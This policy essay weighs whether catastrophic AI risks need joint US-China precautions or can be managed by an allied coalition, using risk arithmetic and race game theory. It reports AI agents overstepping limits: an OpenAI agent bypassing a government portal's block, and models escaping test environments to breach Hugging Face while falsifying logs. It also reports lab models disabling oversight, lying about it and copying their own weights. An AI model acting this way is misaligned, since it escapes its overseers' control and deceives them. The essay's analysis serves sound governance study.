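# Do catastrophic AI risks require rival powers to act together, or can allied states manage them alone?

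## The two positions and what they disagree about

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm that spreads far beyond the country where it starts. People who accept this disagree about which governments have to act. Some argue that the states able to cause such harm, above all the United States and China, must take precautions, either separately or by agreement, because no one else can do it for them. Others argue that the United States and its allies, most of them democracies, can contain the danger without China's help if they keep their technical lead and set the rules.

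The dispute is about *catastrophic AI risk*, which is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control. Lesser harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, matter little to the dispute because a country can regulate them at home whatever its rivals do.

### The case for involving rivals, in five claims

Broken into steps, the case for action by rival powers runs like this:

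1. Some harms from AI could be catastrophic.
2. Those harms would cross borders.
3. Developers in more than one rival state could cause them.
4. No state or alliance can shield itself from what the others' systems do, or control what the others build.
5. So the powers that could cause the harm must act, either in parallel or together.

Advocates often infer claim 5 directly from claim 2. Ryan (2026) writes in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that risks with global consequences "require governance that is global in reach". But a harm can cross borders even when a rival can do nothing to prevent it. Suppose only American companies could build a model that helps people design a pathogen. American law would then protect Chinese citizens as well as American ones, and Beijing would have no developer to restrain. Claims 3 and 4 rule that situation out, and most of the disagreement is about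 them.

Governments endorsed claims 1 and 2 in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". They were concerned about both deliberate misuse of models and unintended failures of control. *Loss of control* is the extreme form of such a failure, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

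The declaration focuses on the most capable systems. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest current level of general capability, so a model can lose the label when better ones appear. Regulators who want a firmer threshold tend to define it by *compute*, the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. South Korea and China both use a reference point near 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website.

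Claim 2 makes the danger a *transboundary risk*, one that people in one country create and that can harm people in others. A recent incident is a small example, though it was nowhere near a catastrophe. VOA reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that, according to Australia, an agent from the American company OpenAI had breached an Australian government health data portal. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps.

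The two positions disagree little about claim 3 as it applies today. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, names China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing the frontier. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London institute Chatham House, also puts the two countries far ahead of all others.

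The argument needs both halves of Claim 4. A state could live with a reckless rival if it could defend itself well enough, by patching its software or preparing for epidemics, or if it could keep the rival from building the dangerous system at all. Two common practices make it harder to keep a rival from building one. Some developers release *open-weight models*, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them, and no government can recall them afterwards. Others use *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, with or without the original developer's consent. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale, though it competes with them and has money at stake.

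### What the coalition view accepts and what it disputes

A *like-minded coalition* is a group of states that join together because of shared values or alliances, set rules for themselves and exclude rivals. Its advocates usually accept that AI could do catastrophic harm that would cross borders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to coordinate against biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Anthropic acknowledges that a range of frontier AI risks could require the US and China to engage with each other.

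They disagree with the other side about claim 3 or claim 4. One reply is that Chinese developers may eventually be able to build dangerous systems, but the *allied lead*, meaning the time by which the best models of the United States and its allies are ahead of the best models elsewhere, might be long enough to matter. A two-year lead would give the leader time to build defences and settle rules while only its models have the newest dangerous abilities, whereas a rival one month behind would soon have the same abilities.

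Another reply addresses the half of claim 4 about control. On this view, allies can limit what a rival builds through *export controls*, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or access to them abroad. This is plausible because most of the companies behind the best chips are in allied countries, even though frontier developers work in two rival ones. Anthropic lists Nvidia, AMD and Micron in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, in the Netherlands. Anthropic also cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will produce only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia. Further up the supply chain, however, the allies depend on China. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cites International Energy Agency data in which China is the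 dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals.

Part of the dispute is about when to involve rivals. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety but thinks they go best when the United States has a large lead. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join the coalition. Someone who wants rivals involved from the start could agree with both about the goal and still think they are pursuing it in the wrong order.

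Amodei and Anthropic also have a worry that the five claims don't cover, which is that an authoritarian government with the best AI could make repression permanent and dominate other states militarily. Someone who gives that worry enough weight might accept all five claims and still favour a coalition, because dealing with Beijing as an equal would seem too risky.

### One precaution in three forms

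Claim 5 allows for action "in parallel or together", and the two are easy to confuse. One precaution that illustrates the difference is testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it.

*Parallel action* means that several states take similar precautions, each by its own decision and without a binding agreement. GCSP describes several examples. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety organisation Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme-risk abilities before release, and draft and published standards in China take a similar approach. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody negotiated these measures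 as a package, so the Shanghai requirement would stand even if the United States dropped its scheme.

*Coordinated action* means that states agree on precautions, so what each one does depends on what the others do. In the testing case, Washington and Beijing might agree on a common set of tests, and each might promise to hold back any model that fails, as long as the other does the same. Such promises raise the problem of *verification*, which is how each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Parallel action doesn't need verification because no state has promised anything.

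The two governments have so far discussed much looser arrangements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as HeadTopics reported in *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This would be only a weak form of coordination, because it would not oblige either side to make a decision about any particular model. They have also agreed to set up an *incident channel*, a direct line through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. Even this channel would need some parallel action. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules making its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

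The allied states' version of the same precaution dates from the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with ten AI companies, backed testing new models for risks to national security and public safety. China had joined the summit's declaration but is not listed among these countries. The governments planned to work towards shared testing methods and, where they safely could, to share results with other countries where a model would be used. They spoke of collaborating with governments that had "aligned interests".

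### From Bletchley to 2026

Both positions were represented at Bletchley, and for a while the inclusive one seemed to be gaining. Two weeks after the summit, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Those talks started badly. Four people who attended the 2024 session in Switzerland told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic matter and turned quickly to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In November 2024, the two countries nonetheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

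The argument had become sharper outside government. In his widely read essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, answered that such a race makes sense only if someone can win it, and that no country wins by building the system first if nobody knows how to control it. He added that a rival that expects to fall permanently behind might attack before that happens.

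The second Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, according to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The administration focused on allied supply chains, and in December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding grouping that has since grown to 26 signatories.

Then in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Some people took this as a reason to protect the lead, and others as a reason to talk. Anthropic pointed out that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to use it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had revived discussion of an emergency channel.

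American policy has since followed both positions. In September Washington and Beijing agreed to a regular dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. That month, ten Pax Silica partners also signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains against dependence on China. China launched its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July, and it had 37 members by November.

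### Who holds which view

One side wants rival powers to act together. Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, holds that AI safety, like climate change and nuclear security, is a problem no bloc can solve internally. Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI similarly argued in The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* that China has both the desire and the expertise to help. Ryan wants a United Nations process on verification and an authority, wider than any coalition, over the most dangerous systems. Xi has told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Since this is a Chinese newspaper's account of a summit, it is evidence of Beijing's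 public position and not much more.

Amodei and Anthropic are the most explicit defenders of the coalition. Aschenbrenner's position is close to theirs but puts more weight on winning. It resembles the view that whoever first reaches something like general intelligence will gain the strategic advantage. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, attributes that view to many American policymakers and think tanks. Coalition advocates need not share it, and Amodei's plan would admit less friendly states that meet its standards.

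Many people hold a mixture of the two positions. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, foresees universal bodies for some tasks and narrow groups of like-minded states for others, and approves of Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley. Wilkinson and colleagues favour global coordination but consider it nearly impossible now, and expect an opportunity only after a crisis. GCSP hopes for separate national measures that happen to fit together. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, considers talks with Beijing useful for building confidence, but he told a panel that September's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows, according to VOA.

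Trump is harder to assign to either position. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. By Bessent's account, he has also agreed with Xi that humans must always take part in military decisions made with it. Smaller powers have also avoided committing to one position. Australia and Singapore signed the November declaration on supply chains. Within days, Australia had agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister was discussing cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

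## Which AI harms cross borders, and whose action could prevent them

Four dangers come up most often in arguments about cross-border AI risk: AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and wars that start or grow because armed forces rely on AI. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, treats all four as reasons for Washington and Beijing to deal with each other directly. But the dangers differ a good deal in who can cause them and who can stop them.

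Some AI harms that cross borders are small. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. Tran argues that a catastrophic harm would exceed any single state's capacity to regulate or repair it, so purely national responses would be inadequate. That argument is mainly about liability and compensation after the damage. One government may still be able to prevent a disaster that it could not repair.

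### How precautions in different countries combine

Economists classify problems of this kind by how the efforts of separate parties combine. Jack Hirshleifer set out this classification in 1983, and Scott Barrett applied it to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

Suppose several families live on a low island, and each builds the stretch of sea wall in front of its own land. The sea comes in where the wall is lowest, so everyone's safety depends on the family that builds the lowest stretch. This is called *weakest-link* protection. Smallpox eradication was another example, because the disease threatened every country until Somalia, the last country with natural cases, stopped its spread in 1977.

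With *best-shot* protection, the largest single effort determines the outcome. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one successful deflection would save everybody, even if other countries had done nothing. Under *summation*, efforts add up, and one can substitute for another. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions does the same good whichever country does it. Mathematically, protection equals the minimum of the efforts in the weakest-link case, the maximum under best-shot, and the total under summation.

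A coalition can supply best-shot protection alone if one of its members is capable enough, and it can contribute its own share when protection depends on the sum of all states' efforts. Weakest-link protection is harder. If a state outside the coalition can cause the harm and takes less care, the coalition must persuade it to take more care or remove its ability to cause the harm.

### Biological weapons

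In most scenarios, the attacker is a person or small group that wants to start an epidemic but lacks the training. An AI model could explain the steps, suggest materials and work out why an experiment failed. The attacker may use a model from another country, and a contagious pathogen would travel across borders with the people it infected. A poison would do most of its harm near where it was released.

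Models do well on written tests of the relevant knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence published before December 2025, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. It describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, although the tests had not shown that the models would do so.

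Evidence about what people can do with this help is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite one developer's study that found models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks, while earlier studies found little or no effect. The largest public experiment so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had minimal laboratory experience and were split at random. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

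Both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence, working in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference wasn't significant either (P = 0.059). AI users tended to get further through the procedures even when they didn't finish. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

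So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion. Participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is decent evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

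If practical skill and materials are still serious obstacles, a country can do a lot to protect itself. Bengio and colleagues list screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new diseases, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and reducing the spread of infection indoors. A good vaccine is close to a best-shot defence, because one country can develop it for everyone. But DNA screening is only as strong as its weakest link, because a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another in a country that doesn't check. No country can count on keeping out a contagious disease that starts abroad.

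Model safeguards are also only as strong as the weakest, because an attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model without effective safeguards. While only allied companies have models that capable, allied governments can set the level of protection. Once a Chinese model is as capable, the precautions taken by its developer and the Chinese government matter as much as anyone's, especially if the developer publishes the weights and users can remove the safeguards. Even if frontier developers on both sides were careful, attackers could still get help from specialised biological AI tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

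### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks can cross borders within seconds, and attackers don't have to leave their own country. States and criminal groups already use AI for them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state sponsored. The hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Bengio and colleagues repeat Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in the intrusion and people stepped in only at critical decision points. That estimate comes from the company whose model the hackers used, and outsiders can't easily check it.

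The suspected attackers in that case were Chinese, but they used an American model, so Anthropic could block accounts and look for similar behaviour. A coalition could require all its developers to do the same. These measures would achieve much less against hackers who had an equally good Chinese model. Chinese safety rules might not help either, since a government that sponsors espionage is unlikely to let its own AI regulations obstruct it.

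Two incidents in 2026 had no human attacker. In one, on 18 June, OpenAI's agent breached the Australian health portal, which holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When the portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way around the block and into non-public files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August. It told the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

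The damage was slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports OpenAI's statement that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Still, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

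In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains that the attack began with a malicious dataset that let the agent run code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent then gained higher access rights and moved through the internal network. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

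OpenAI said the models were undergoing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and gained access to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs in the preceding weeks that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that there were no reports of general-purpose AI conducting an end-to-end cyberattack in the real world. Hugging Face later used the phrase "end to end" to describe the July breach.

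Both incidents began at OpenAI, an American company. The Medicare breach shows that an AI accident in one country can reach another, and the Hugging Face attack shows that such an accident can be much larger. Neither shows that prevention required China's participation. OpenAI could have prevented both by containing its tests better, and the American government could have required it to. The incidents support claim 2, that harms cross borders, but give no evidence for claim 3, that developers in rival states can cause them. They still pose a problem for the coalition view, because Australia's alliance with America didn't protect it or even get it a prompt warning. A coalition would have to control its own members' developers before its technical lead did much for anyone's safety.

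An exposed country can do more about cyberattacks than about the other dangers, because it can patch software, monitor networks and retire old systems. The breached Medicare portal was old, and the government now wants to move its data to a better-protected platform. AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Protection against cyberattacks is mostly a sum of many efforts, although a patch for widely used software is closer to a best shot because one developer can write it for everyone who installs it.

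None of these cases came near catastrophe. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the United States and China would probably focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm. His example, an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital, would still be far smaller than a catastrophe.

### Loss of control

Loss of control could begin with any developer of a sufficiently capable system, or with someone who used such a system carelessly. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for it. The system must be able to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving its overseers and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use those abilities harmfully, either because someone directs it to or because training has given it goals that nobody intended. And people must deploy it with enough access to do damage, such as access to cloud computing or financial systems.

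A system that met all three conditions could reach other countries over the same networks that cyberattacks use. It might also copy itself onto computers abroad, beyond the reach of the government where it started. Researchers have seen early versions of some of these abilities in laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied files that researchers had presented as its own code and weights onto a new server. In other tests, models could not reliably complete some steps needed to replicate themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power.

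Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause loss of control. They also reported that experts disagree deeply. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Their evidence stops in late 2025, and part of it is now out of date because models in the Hugging Face attack evaded restrictions and acted together outside a laboratory. The attack was a serious failure of control, but Hugging Face contained it and the operators recovered.

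*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) splits the path to catastrophe into separate steps, including the initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The 2026 incidents are good evidence for the initial failure, some evidence for spread, and almost no evidence for the later steps.

A country's ordinary cyber defences might slow down a system that escaped elsewhere, but how well they would work is unknown, and they would fail if the system really had become impossible to stop. Prevention at the source therefore matters more here than in the cyber case, but it requires every developer capable of building such a system to contain it. If four developers contain their systems perfectly and a fifth does not, the fifth can still cause the disaster. China's precautions therefore matter once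 a Chinese developer can build a system that dangerous, and American precautions matter for the same reason.

One party's effort could make up for another's neglect in two ways. A developer might discover a reliable method of controlling advanced systems and share it, which would be a best shot as long as the others adopted it. Or a country with better AI might use it to defend against a rival's escaped system. Nobody has demonstrated either. The conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks remain poorly understood, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference by a team with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge. Without that understanding, it is hard to know whether any developer's precautions, Chinese or American, are good enough.

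### Military escalation

Only states with substantial armed forces, above all those with nuclear weapons, can create a catastrophic risk of unintended conflict through military AI. Sullivan argues that military AI makes such a conflict more likely because it shortens the time for decisions and changes how each side deters the other. Tran adds that using AI in nuclear command systems could lead to miscalculation.

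One country's warning system might mistake a naval exercise for preparations to attack, leading its commanders to put their missiles on alert. The other country's system could then detect the alert and recommend a response within minutes. Even if each system did roughly what its designers intended, together they would leave people too little time to find the original mistake.

A mistake by a military AI system could lead to an attack on another country, and the conflict could draw in allies on both sides. A country has few ways to shield itself from a nuclear exchange. It can slow its own decisions and keep people in charge of them, which would help even if its rival did nothing, because a commander with time to check a warning may recognise a false alarm. But it can't prevent the rival's system from making the first mistake, so a careless rival can undo much of the benefit of its precautions.

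Military AI is the clearest case for involving China. A coalition that excludes China can regulate its members' forces, and better chips may give those forces better AI, but China would still have an army and nuclear weapons, and its own ways of using AI with them. The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons addressed one part of this danger, and it needed China because some of the weapons were Chinese. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of any incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

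The logical case for involving rivals is strongest for this danger, but the evidence is much thinner than for the others. Sullivan and Tran offer arguments but don't measure how often AI would cause or prevent a mistake. Bengio and colleagues don't give military escalation its own section, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh deliberately exclude military uses.

| Harm | Who can create it | How it reaches other countries | Can the exposed country defend itself? | Whose precautions matter |
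|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | People with a capable model, materials and some laboratory skill | Use of foreign models; contagious disease | Partly, through disease surveillance, drugs and vaccines | Every developer whose model gives real help, and DNA suppliers everywhere (weakest link); vaccine developers (best shot) |
| Cyberattack | States, criminals, and developers whose agents exceed their instructions | Computer networks | To a large extent, though defences have gaps | Developers and the owners of exposed systems (mostly summation) |
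| Loss of control | Any developer or user of a sufficiently capable system | Networks, and possibly copies on foreign computers | Unknown, and probably poorly once the system has spread | Every developer of such systems (weakest link) |
| Military escalation | States that use AI in powerful armed forces | Military action, which may draw in allies | Hardly, apart from slowing its own decisions | Both sides of a possible conflict (mostly weakest link) |

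A coalition can manage the risks of biological weapons and loss of control without China only as long as Chinese developers stay below the dangerous level of capability. If they pass it, how far the coalition can reduce the total risk alone depends on how much of that risk comes from them.

### A worked example with five developers

The weakest-link idea is a little too simple for accidents, because a careless developer may be lucky and a careful one unlucky. Probabilities capture this better. Suppose that five developers can each cause the same catastrophe, and that each has some chance of doing so over a given period. If these chances are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

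total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the chance that one developer causes no catastrophe. Multiplying them gives the chance that none of the five causes one, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

Suppose four of the five developers belong to a coalition and each has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, while the fifth, an outsider, has a 10% risk. The chance that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 0.865, so the total risk is 13.5%. If the coalition cuts the risk from each of its developers to 0.1%, the total falls only to 10.4%, and no further effort within the coalition can bring it below the outsider's 10%.

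The result is very different if the starting risks are swapped. With the four insiders at 10% each and the outsider at 1%, the total risk is 35.0%. If the coalition cuts each member's risk to 0.1%, the total drops to 1.4% without the outsider's help.

| Starting risks | Total at the start | Coalition cuts its risks to 0.1% each | Only the outsider cuts its risk to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders 1% each, outsider 10% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 4.0% |
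| Insiders 10% each, outsider 1% | 35.0% | 1.4% | 34.5% |

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Both 2026 incidents came from an American developer, but that isn't enough to conclude that the insiders are the riskier group. American companies may run more of the most capable agents, and similar accidents elsewhere may not become public. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so the number of known incidents depends partly on how often they are detected or disclosed.

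The assumption of independence ignores that developers can fail for the same reason. They may use the same software, copy one another's training methods or rely on the same faulty safety test, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that shared models and infrastructure can make failures correlated. If each developer's own risk stays the same, this overlap lowers the chance that at least one fails but raises the chance that several fail at once. With complete overlap, the chance of at least one failure equals the largest single risk. In the example with the risky outsider, that chance would fall only from 13.5% to 10%, while with risky insiders it would fall from 35.0% to 10%.

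One developer's choices can also change another's risk. If the coalition published its safety methods and the outsider used them to halve its risk to 5%, the total would fall to 5.4%, much lower than the coalition could get it by improving only its own developers. But the coalition's precautions could instead raise the outsider's risk. If they slowed the coalition's developers down, the outsider might see a chance to overtake them and skip some tests. If its risk rose from 10% to 15% as a result, the total would be 15.3%, higher than before the coalition took any precautions.

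## When separate national caution is enough and when agreement is needed

The outsider in that last calculation skipped tests because it saw a chance to get ahead. Its rivals could reason the same way, and everyone could end up running a risk that nobody wanted. Suppose two developers each need three months to test a new model. If only one skips the tests, it gets three months ahead of the other. If both test or both skip, neither gets ahead, but skipping leaves two models untested.

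Even under competition, a developer will run the tests for its own sake if skipping them is dangerous enough, whatever anyone else does. Whether rivals need an agreement therefore depends on how dangerous each thinks hurrying is and how much each fears coming second.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

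A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The simplest version assumes that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

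s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose every team can see every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore cuts its safety level, s, only until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the runner-up, which happens at s = Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. The leader takes almost no precautions when a rival is right behind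 it, and can choose complete safety only when it is far enough ahead.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own. But when μ and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

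Both sides of the wider dispute can use this result. Coalition advocates can point out that a large lead gives the leader room to be careful. Their opponents can reply that a small lead gives the leader a reason to be reckless, and that reducing enmity makes everyone safer whatever the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

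In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the race ends when it wins, whereas real developers can cause accidents at any time, whether they are ahead or behind. The information that does harm in the model is also only about capability. Knowing that a rival is taking precautions may be what a nervous state needs before it will take its own.

### A game between two states

A smaller game shows when that knowledge matters. Two states each choose to develop AI carefully or to race. The numbers are made up and only illustrate the reasoning.

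If both states are careful, each gets a benefit of 50 and there is no catastrophe. If only one races, it gets 100 and its careful rival gets 0, unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability p. If both race, neither gains an advantage, so each gets 50 unless there is a catastrophe, which now has probability q. In a catastrophe, each state loses 1,000, whoever caused it.

A lone racer thus gets 100 with probability 1 − p and loses 1,000 with probability p, which averages out at 100 − 1,100p. The other averages follow in the same way:

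| One state's choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 50 | −1,000p |
| Race | 100 − 1,100p | 50 − 1,050q |

Racing against a careful rival pays only if 100 − 1,100p is more than 50, so p must be below 50/1,100, or about 4.5%. Racing against a rival that is also racing pays if 50 − 1,050q is more than −1,000p. Three pairs of risks lead to three quite different situations:

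| Risks | Careful, rival careful | Race, rival careful | Careful, rival races | Race, rival races | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, q = 4% | 50 | 78 | −20 | 8 | Both race |
| p = 10%, q = 12% | 50 | −10 | −100 | −76 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| p = 10%, q = 20% | 50 | −10 | −100 | −160 | Both are careful |

When p is 2% and q is 4%, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 8 each, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side would gain by breaking a promise to be careful, so limits need enforcement. Racing gets a state 28 more than care either way, so the expected penalty for racing has to be higher than 28. If a state thinks it has only a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be above 56. The penalty needed therefore depends on how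 well each side can check what the other is doing.

When p is 10% and q is 12%, a state wants to be careful if its rival is careful and to race if its rival races. This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Neither state wants to cheat, so an agreement mainly has to reassure each that the other will be careful. At these risks, a state should be careful if it thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that its rival will be. If p were 5% and q were 6%, it would need to be about 88% sure.

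When p is 10% and q is 20%, taking precautions is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. Two rivals that both understood this would each take precautions without a treaty.

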